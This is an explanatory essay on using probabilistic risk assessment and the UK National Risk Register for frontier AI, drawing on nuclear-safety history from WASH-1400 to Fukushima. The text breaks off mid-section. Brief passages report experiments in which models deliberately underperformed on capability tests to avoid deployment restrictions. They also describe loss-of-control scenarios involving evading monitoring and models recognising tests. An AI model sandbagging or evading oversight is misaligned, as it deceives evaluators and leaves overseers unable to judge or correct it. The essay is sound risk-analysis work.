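# Probabilistic risk assessment and national risk registers for frontier AI

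## What it means to put a number on an AI catastrophe

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance and consequences of accidents by modelling the sequences of failures that lead to them. The nuclear and aerospace industries developed it in the mid-twentieth century for machines that rarely fail but cause great damage when they do. A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks, usually with a score for the likelihood and impact of each. Researchers and some governments have begun to apply both tools to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are concerned with catastrophe, meaning harm on a national or global scale.

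Regulators have started to ask for such assessments, although there is no agreed way to do them. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define the phrase and that specialists have not agreed on what it should mean. The paper came out of a workshop with 22 experts and is mostly a list of open questions.

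### Three questions

Risk analysts once had trouble agreeing on what their own subject was. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, suggesting that each author define the word and explain the choice. A definition from the first issue of the society's journal fared better. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions:

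1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

One full answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. If an analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst, the totals form a curve that gives the probability of damage at or above any given level. A risk-analysis text from the Hoover Institution (2025) cites the same definition more than four decades later.

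Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than use the common shorthand of probability *times* consequence. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths both give ten expected deaths. A single averaged figure hides the fact that a health ministry could handle the first event with its ordinary budget, while the second would overwhelm any country.

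The definition relies on a finite list of scenarios, but the number of possible scenarios is unlimited, a weakness that critics of an early reactor study had already pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding one row to the table to cover everything the analysts had not thought of. They argued that analysts have evidence about this row too, because nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is of some use for a type of machine with a long operating history, but for frontier AI the extra row may hold a large part of the risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats this as the central limitation of current analysis, because many of the possible harms are both unobserved and unanticipated, and analysts get stuck on what could go wrong before they can ask how likely it is.

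### Two routes to catastrophe

Most scenarios that analysts write down follow one of two routes. In the first, people misuse AI to do harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes criminal and state-associated groups already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also describes several developers who added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

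The second route is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop them. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and say these would require three conditions. The system would need the capability to undermine control, for instance by evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It would also need a propensity to use that capability harmfully, either because someone directed it to or because training had given it goals its developers did not intend. Finally, people would have to deploy it in a setting where it had enough access and permissions to do damage. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in the relevant areas.

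Experts disagree widely about how likely this second route is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, written in 2023 and updated in April 2025, the UK Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but added that many experts see one as highly unlikely.

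Cybercrime and terrorism existed before AI, so an analyst estimating the risk of catastrophe from misuse can start with the historical rate of attacks. The analyst then estimates uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises an attacker's chance of success or the scale of harm. For loss of control, there is no comparable historical rate to start from.

The probability also depends on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, California's law SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Other writers use the word to mean the end of humanity. Two people could give probabilities a thousandfold apart only because they had different events in mind.

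### Frequency and degree of belief

People also mean different things by "probability". It can mean a frequency, such as the share of heads in ten thousand coin tosses or the number of accidents at a hundred reactors over thirty years. It can also mean a degree of belief, a number for how confident someone is that a statement is true. Kaplan and Garrick thought both senses were legitimate and that much of the dispute between their defenders was about vocabulary, so they called the first "frequency" and the second "probability".

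They used a lottery basket to show that a degree of belief can have a definite meaning. The basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, well mixed, and you are about to draw one blindfolded. They define a probability of 0.632 as your confidence that the number will be 632 or lower. If you then say that your horse has a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow, a listener knows how confident you are, although the race will happen only once. The scale therefore also works for events that have no frequency, such as a mission to Mars, which was Kaplan's later example of a "one shot" situation.

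An analyst can also combine the two ideas. If they can imagine many repetitions of a situation but have not observed them, they can assign probabilities to the possible frequencies and say, for example, "I am 90% confident that this happens less than once in a thousand years." Kaplan considered this the most useful of the formats.

Any probability assigned to an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, even if it comes from extensive calculation, because no such catastrophe has happened and nobody can rerun the present decade to count how often one would occur.

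Kaplan insisted that evidence should determine the number through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief when new evidence comes in. Two rational people with identical information must then arrive at the same probability. Debates about AI fall far short of this standard. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to differing views on future capabilities, how systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and present data settle none of these. Readers therefore have good reason to ask whose belief a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe expresses and what it is based on.

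### What four clean years prove

One could object that some evidence does exist, because the public has used general-purpose AI widely since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 without a catastrophe. If we count those four years as four trials, how much should they reassure us?

Medical statisticians meet the same problem whenever a small trial of a new treatment produces no serious side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set out the calculation. If an event has the same probability π in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit on π is the value at which that chance has fallen to some small level α, and solving for it gives

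π = 1 − α^(1/n)

At the usual 95% confidence level, α is 0.05, and the limit for four years is 1 minus the fourth root of 0.05, or about 0.53. So four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at that confidence level, with a catastrophe rate of about 53% a year.

The 53% figure is a ceiling, not an estimate. If the true rate were 53% a year, four years without an event would still occur about one time in twenty. Lower rates fit the record better, but nearly all of them fit it well. The chance of four years without an event is 66% at a rate of 10% a year, 96% at 1%, and 99.6% at 0.1%. The last two rates differ tenfold, which would matter enormously to a government, but they are hard to distinguish with four years of data. Lowering the ceiling to 10% would take a record of 29 years without an event, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

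Even with Bayes' theorem, an estimate based on a few years without a catastrophe depends heavily on what the analyst believed at the start. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that the rate is either 10% or 1% a year, with equal confidence in each. After four years without a catastrophe, that analyst should put 41% on the higher rate. A second analyst, who started with only 10% on the higher rate, should now put 7% on it. Both have moved toward the lower rate, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 40 percentage points to 34.

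A long record of survival can show that a risk is small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Only a species that has survived can count its years, but accounting for this survivorship bias shifted the limits by less than a factor of two in the paper's simplest model. The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or fallen over that time. The paper says the bound offers no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological war. AI is also a new risk, so the bound does not cover it.

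A clean record also depends on how hard someone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of "zero events" by asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. Nobody would overlook a national catastrophe, but near misses, events that passed some of the stages leading to a serious accident and then stopped, would be more plentiful evidence and are much easier to overlook. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers highlight successes over failures, and the paper notes that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

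### Why the rate will not hold still

Even the 53% figure assumes that each year carries the same risk, which few people would defend for AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) reported that the frontier time horizon doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace it grows more than a hundredfold in four years, so the four trials in the clean record involved systems with very different capabilities.

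Even forecasters who follow AI closely can underestimate its progress. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of roughly five hours, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that the growth rate of time horizons is better established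 than their length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Capability is not the same as risk, and defences may improve too, so none of this establishes how fast the danger is growing, or even that it is growing. It does undermine the inference from past to future, because if the annual risk changes, years without a catastrophe constrain only the average risk over those years. If the chance of catastrophe is a steady 1% a year, the chance of getting through four years without one is 96%. It is also 96% if the annual chance starts at 0.1% and triples each year. But in the fifth year, the chance of catastrophe is 1% in the first case and about 8% in the second.

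Waiting for better data also carries risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave its population exposed.

### Adversaries and shared weaknesses

Conventional PRA developed around equipment such as pumps and valves, but AI misuse involves attackers who look for gaps in the defences. If a developer blocks one way of extracting dangerous help from a model, they try another, so the probability that a safeguard fails depends partly on how well it worked before. The historical baseline for misuse is also eroding. Jackson and colleagues warn that as criminals make AI part of their ordinary operations, it will become harder to find attacks carried out without it, and therefore harder to tell how much AI added.

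In loss-of-control scenarios, the adversary may be the system under assessment. Unlike a valve, an AI model may perform differently on a test depending on what it has been told about the consequences. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

Safeguards may also share a weakness. Developers layer them, combining tests before release, training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring after release. If two layers each fail one time in a hundred, independently, both fail together one time in ten thousand. But if a single trick defeats both, the chance stays near one in a hundred. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A model that can recognise when someone is testing it is a plausible source of one, since every test relies on the model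 behaving as it would in use. Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Accounting for dependence takes a lot of work, because five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate and ten parameters have forty-five.

When data are lacking, analysts commonly use scenario analysis or expert elicitation. Scenario analysis describes several plausible futures in detail, often without probabilities, so that planners can test a policy against each of them. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements, and it has long been used in fields such as nuclear safety. However, Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no prior data to calibrate against.

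## Nuclear reactors: where probabilistic risk assessment was first tested

In 1972 US officials wanted to know the probability of a meltdown in one of the large water-cooled reactors that utilities were building across the country. No such accident had ever happened. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate it. A modern reactor has thousands of safety components, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling".

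Rasmussen's team published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, after a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over the AEC's regulatory work. The NRC study, which most people call WASH-1400 after its document number, took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The NRC counts it as the first full-scope use of PRA.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split atoms go on decaying. Unless water carries that heat away, the fuel melts and may release radioactivity. The probability of a meltdown is therefore mostly the probability that every means of cooling fails.

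### Forward from a broken pipe

An event tree starts with one initiating event and traces what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Rasmussen's team used a large break in a cooling pipe as an example. Four safeguards matter after the break: electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Each either works or fails, so the tree has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. But the other systems depend on electricity, so the eight paths that begin with a power failure reduce to one.

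The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch, given whatever has already gone wrong. The team estimated that a large break would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In a smaller tree with only two safeguards, suppose that power fails 1 time in 500 and that emergency cooling, when it has power, fails 1 time in 10,000.

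| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Power works, cooling works | No melt | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Power works, cooling fails | Core melts | 1 in 100 million |
| Power fails, so cooling cannot run | Core melts | 1 in 5 million |

The two melt paths add up to about 2.1 in 10 million, and the power failure accounts for 95% of that. An engineer with money for one improvement should spend it on the power supply, since even perfect pumps would barely change the total.

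### Backward to the parts

Whole safety systems fail too rarely to count, so the figures of 1 in 500 and 1 in 10,000 come from fault trees. To build one, an analyst starts from the unwanted event and works backward to parts, such as valves and switches, that fail often enough to leave a record.

Two kinds of gate connect the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above. The safeguards in the team's example need alternating current to drive them and direct current for the controls that switch them on, so losing either one disables them. For two independent inputs the rule is

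P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

If each supply fails 1 time in 1,000, the result is 0.001999. Analysts usually drop the tiny last term and use 0.002, the 1 in 500 given above.

Under an AND gate, every input must fail. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail. If the inputs are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

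Now suppose the emergency cooling has two backup pumps that draw water through a single valve, and either pump is enough. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the valve once in 10,000. The cooling fails if the valve fails OR if pump A AND pump B fail.

A cut set is any combination of failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. Here the minimal cut sets are the valve alone, and the two pumps together. The valve plus pump A is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal, because the valve's failure is enough by itself. Adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, 1 in 10,000 for the valve and 1 in a million for the pumps, gives about 1 in 10,000 overall. Listing the cut sets also makes it clear that a single valve failure can still cause the event, despite the spare pump.

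### Two pumps, one cause

The one-in-a-million figure for the pumps leaves out common-cause failures. The same technician may have serviced both pumps badly, or they may have come from the same faulty batch.

Suppose that 10% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. Each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands, so the shared cause disables both once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures are independent, with a probability of 0.0009 per demand for each pump, and coincide less than once in a million demands. The pair therefore fails together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times the rate in the first calculation.

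A third identical pump would not help much. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion, but if the shared cause disables the third pump too, the chance stays near 1 in 10,000. A very small probability from a fault tree is therefore a reason to check what the analyst assumed about independence. Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes at every stage of the analysis but admitted it could not prove that it had found them all.

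### The estimate of 1975

The team analysed two plants in detail and estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. This estimate was about fifty times higher than the often-quoted figure of one in a million.

Much of the difference came from accidents less dramatic than the rupture of a large pipe, which safety analysis had concentrated on. The team found that breaks between half an inch and two inches across were about ten times as likely as large ones, and that the emergency cooling for them was not much more reliable. In one of the two plants, small breaks contributed more to the chance of a core melt than anything else. Human error and maintenance mistakes played an important part in roughly half the safety systems.

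The team found that an accident could start at a pair of valves separating the high-pressure cooling water from pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. Nobody would notice if one valve stuck open. If the second then failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment building, and radioactivity would have a direct path to the open air. The team calculated that testing the valves monthly would make this accident about 20 times less likely.

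The overall estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year depended on the model, because experience alone could not support a figure that low. Counting military reactors, the team had almost 2,000 reactor-years without a nuclear accident that affected the public. By the formula for clean records in the previous section, that supports an upper limit of about 1 in 670 per reactor-year at 95% confidence.

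The executive summary also said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, roughly once in a million years. It put the probability of the worst accident the team reported, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion per plant per year. These figures did not cover sabotage. The team thought reactors were hard to sabotage successfully, but said it had found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try.

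### The regulator steps back

Critics attacked the study, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about its executive summary. The NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It also called the study's method, event trees and fault trees, the best available tool where the data were adequate.

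In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. Its chairman sent Congress a statement in which the agency withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). In the same statement, the NRC supported wider use of PRA in regulation.

The accompanying instructions to staff show that these positions are compatible. Staff could use PRA to rank accident sequences or compare designs, but they were not to use it to estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data and could handle the uncertainty. If two designs share a mistaken assumption, the error may largely cancel when an engineer compares them, but not when someone compares the risk from a reactor with the risk from meteorites.

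Some in the industry thought Lewis had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* sets the Lewis findings beside earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for utilities. It argues that the study's numbers most likely overstated the risk and that, if they understated it, they did so by less than a factor of four.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock's short history for the NRC, notes that Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more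 risk assessment, and PRA gradually returned to regulation.

The accident confirmed the team's account of how a core might melt, but gave much less support to its estimate of how often this would happen. WASH-1400 counted about 200 reactor-years of US commercial operation by 1975, with some 50 plants running, so the total was probably between 400 and 500 by March 1979. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%, and at the team's upper bound it was 11% to 14%. One early accident can't settle which rate was right, though it is more consistent with the higher one.

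In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The operators there worked out what was happening in time, but no one passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The Lewis group had urged the NRC to learn more from such events, and in 1979 the agency began the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts take a malfunction at a plant, enter the failures that occurred into the plant's risk model, and calculate the probability that those failures would have led to core damage. They class the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. One significant precursor was again at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to its thin inner lining.

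Analysts can use these near misses to estimate a rate of core damage. If events with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage happen once every 1,000 reactor-years, they would cause about one case of core damage per million reactor-years. The estimate uses the observed frequency of near misses, but it still depends on the plant model for the chance that each one would end in core damage.

### A second attempt

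The NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in NUREG-1150, a study it completed in 1990. This time it displayed the uncertainty prominently with every result. *Perspectives and Uses*, the part of NUREG-1150 that compares the plants, gives each core-damage frequency as a range whose upper end is 10 to 100 times its lower end. It also advises caution about any value below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysts may have left out events that matter at that level.

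Where data were missing, the NRC convened seven panels of three to ten experts. Trainers warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers before they estimated any probabilities for reactors. The NRC described the resulting distributions as subjective, so even the mature nuclear method relied partly on degrees of belief.

Two of the five plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, were the ones Rasmussen's team had studied about 15 years earlier. The NRC called such risk assessments "snapshots in time", and the median estimates had since fallen at both plants. At Surry, analysts had discovered that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail, which raised their estimate for the frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the owner had connected the safety systems of the plant's two reactors so that each could back up the other,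 and the net effect was a lower risk.

Differences between analysts can also affect risk estimates more than differences between plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with the Callaway plant in Missouri, which was built to the same design. According to the plants' risk assessments, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Differences in operation could explain part of this gap, but are unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

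### Fukushima and the accident record

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators remained usable. Three reactors melted down.

Long before Fukushima, the NRC's NUREG-1150 found that a station blackout, the loss of all alternating current, was the leading route to core damage at Peach Bottom, whose reactors are of a similar type to Fukushima's. It rated a blackout there as unlikely, largely because the plant had a good maintenance record and four diesel generators that its two reactors could share. Peach Bottom is on a river and faces no tsunami, so Fukushima does not refute that estimate. But Fukushima does show that backup generators, like the third pump in the earlier example, add less protection when a single event, such as a wave, can disable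 nearly all of them. Rasmussen's team had judged that earthquakes, floods and tidal waves would add little to the risk at US plants because designers had to allow for them.

The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000 if Fukushima counts once. WASH-1400 estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. At WASH-1400's upper bound, the expected number would be six.

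The record therefore suggests that the central estimate was too low for the world as a whole and that the upper bound was high enough. However, the comparison is a poor test of the study, because Rasmussen's team modelled two American plants of the early 1970s, and Chernobyl had a quite different design outside the study's scope. The United States alone has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with a rate of 1 in 20,000 and also with 1 in 2,000, so half a century of operation has not narrowed the estimate to within a factor of ten.

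### When the model itself is wrong

A shared cause can defeat two pumps, and a mistake in the analysis can defeat the whole calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. The probability anyone cares about is

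P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed.

Suppose a model gives a one in a billion probability of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, in which case the probability is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the model is wrong and a catastrophe occurs is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one in ten million. That is about 100 times the model's estimate, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, and refining the estimate to one in ten billion would barely change the total.

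Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not overly pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York, which used a chain of about 30 steps to arrive at a risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chain would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Two other researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

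After they repaired the gap, though, the estimated risk was lower than before. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the overall estimate depends heavily on P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate. In the example above, the result depended mostly on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which was assumed. The formula is more useful for identifying the number people need to argue about than for estimating it.

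If an estimated risk is one in a billion, a possible error in the estimate is a reason to think the risk is higher, because the true value can hardly be any lower and almost any other value would raise the average. With middling probabilities, an error could just as well mean that the risk is lower. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both arguments would then have to fail.

With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of error and the same 1 in 10,000 risk if the model is wrong, WASH-1400's core-melt estimate of 1 in 20,000 hardly changes, but its one-in-a-billion figure for the worst accident rises to about 1 in 10 million. Some estimates from physics are similarly sensitive to the chance of error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and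 observes that such a number does not show how likely the estimate itself is to be flawed.

### What the numbers were good for

The best defence of PRA is that it opens the assumptions behind an estimate to challenge, even if the headline probability is wrong. To calculate anything, the analysts had to write down which failures they had considered, how often they expected each to happen and which they treated as independent. Other people could then dispute a particular failure rate or the treatment of a particular valve, where before they could only dispute whether reactors were safe. Because these details were written down, the Lewis group could inspect WASH-1400 part by part and say which parts to keep.

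But even when the numbers are written down, an assessment is open to audit only if outsiders can follow it and someone has to answer their criticisms. The Lewis group also found the study so unclear that reviewers struggled to trace its reasoning, and said that the team had evaded some valid criticisms.

The gains in hardware are easier to verify. A monthly valve test is cheap, and it is worth doing even if the team's probabilities were off by a factor of ten. While the NRC was revising NUREG-1150, the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois committed to changes that would make some of the study's accident sequences less frequent. The agency now combines PRA with engineering judgement in its decisions and has adopted numerical safety goals.

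Wellock thinks probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) did better once it no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could be used to make them safer. An article from the American Nuclear Society warns that PRA's eventual success has made its history seem inevitable and obscured the decades of frustration before WASH-1400.

### What AI lacks

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want to apply PRA to general-purpose AI but acknowledge that much of what the method relies on is missing. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails and combine the results, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Rasmussen's team borrowed much of its data from coal plants and chemical works, because pumps fail for similar reasons wherever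 they are installed. Researchers have drawn fault trees for loss of control of AI, but there are no comparable failure records to supply the probabilities those trees need.

Reactors also change slowly. Surry and Peach Bottom were recognisably the same plants when analysts returned after 15 years, and the improvements had accumulated. A frontier model could be obsolete before a three-year study of it was finished. Its behaviour can change with further training or new tools, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They propose a less precise method, in which assessors place each risk in a broad band of likelihood, perhaps a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. This gives up most of the arithmetic of PRA but keeps the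 written reasoning that made it open to criticism.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that assessing AI risk differs from assessing engineering risk only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and officials still had to decide. NUREG-1150 supports the point, since it too relied on expert panels. But the degree matters, because the nuclear panels filled gaps in an analysis based on thousands of recorded pump and valve failures, while an AI assessment would have to rest almost entirely on expert judgement.

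The model-error argument also works differently for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are often far from tiny. The chance that any present model of the risk is seriously wrong must also be much higher than 1 in 1,000, so the true probability could be much higher or lower than the estimate.

The NRC could appoint a hostile reviewer, publicly disown part of its own study and tell its staff to stop using the numbers in certain ways. It also licenses every commercial reactor in the country, so owners have a strong reason to act on an assessment's findings. No US agency licenses frontier models in this way, and much of the evidence about their risks comes from the companies that sell them.

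Finally, Rasmussen's team could leave out sabotage and still cover most of its subject. An assessment of frontier AI that left out deliberate acts would omit misuse entirely, and in the other route to harm, the system itself may be working against the safeguards.

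## The UK National Risk Register and why AI has no score in it

The British government has to compare 95 risks, including pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks, so it can't build fault trees for each one as Rasmussen's team did for two reactors over three years. Instead it gives almost every risk in its National Risk Register two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. The government first published the register in 2008. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, came out on 14 July 2026 and has no separate entry for AI.

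The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Officials withhold some sensitive risks and merge others into groups, so the government may have assessed a risk that does not appear on the public list. But ministers have explained where they put AI and why.

### How a risk gets its scores

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, responsible for assessing it. A risk must pass a threshold to be included. An earlier edition of the classified assessment, released through the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event happening in the next year. An attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

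The owner then describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Both scores apply to this scenario and not to the hazard in general, so a score for "flooding" is a score for one particular severe flood.

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, or within five years for all other risks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because these threats can change much more quickly. For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the chance from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then convert the result into a percentage.

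Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and international relations. The owner scores each from 0 to 5, and the scores are combined into one. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) includes the thresholds for some indicators.

| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
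| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from industry, charities, universities and elsewhere in government then challenge the owner's work, looking for weak evidence and for inconsistencies between the impact scores of different risks. Finally, officials use the two scores to place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact bands. They also give each score a confidence rating, and on each risk's own page they draw lines from its dot to show the uncertainty.

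For a pandemic, for example, a page from the classified assessment, also released through the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, assumes that half the population falls ill and that, of those people, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. In a population of about 67 million, that is 33.5 million people ill, 1.34 million in hospital and roughly 840,000 dead. The Cabinet Office's public entry, based on the 2023 register, has the same death toll and describes the pandemic as "unmitigated", meaning that the estimate does not account for changes in behaviour or government measures that might slow the disease. The 2026 edition still assumes that up to half the population falls ill. It gives the pandemic an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5 to 25% chance over five years.

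In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency gave a higher figure than the register, putting the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic within five years above 25% (Le Net, 2026, *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*). Like the register, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* uses a five-year horizon and reasonable worst-case scenarios. The figures may differ because the two assessments cover pandemics of different severity, and a mild pandemic is more likely than a severe one. If so, neither percentage means much without its scenario.

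### AI in the editions of 2023, 2025 and 2026

The UK government overhauled its method for the *National Risk Register 2023* after a review that drew on a House of Lords inquiry and included scrutiny by the Royal Academy of Engineering. It extended the time horizon for non-malicious risks to five years. It also restricted the register to acute risks, which are discrete events, such as floods, that may need an emergency response. It removed chronic risks, such as climate change, which are long-running challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life.

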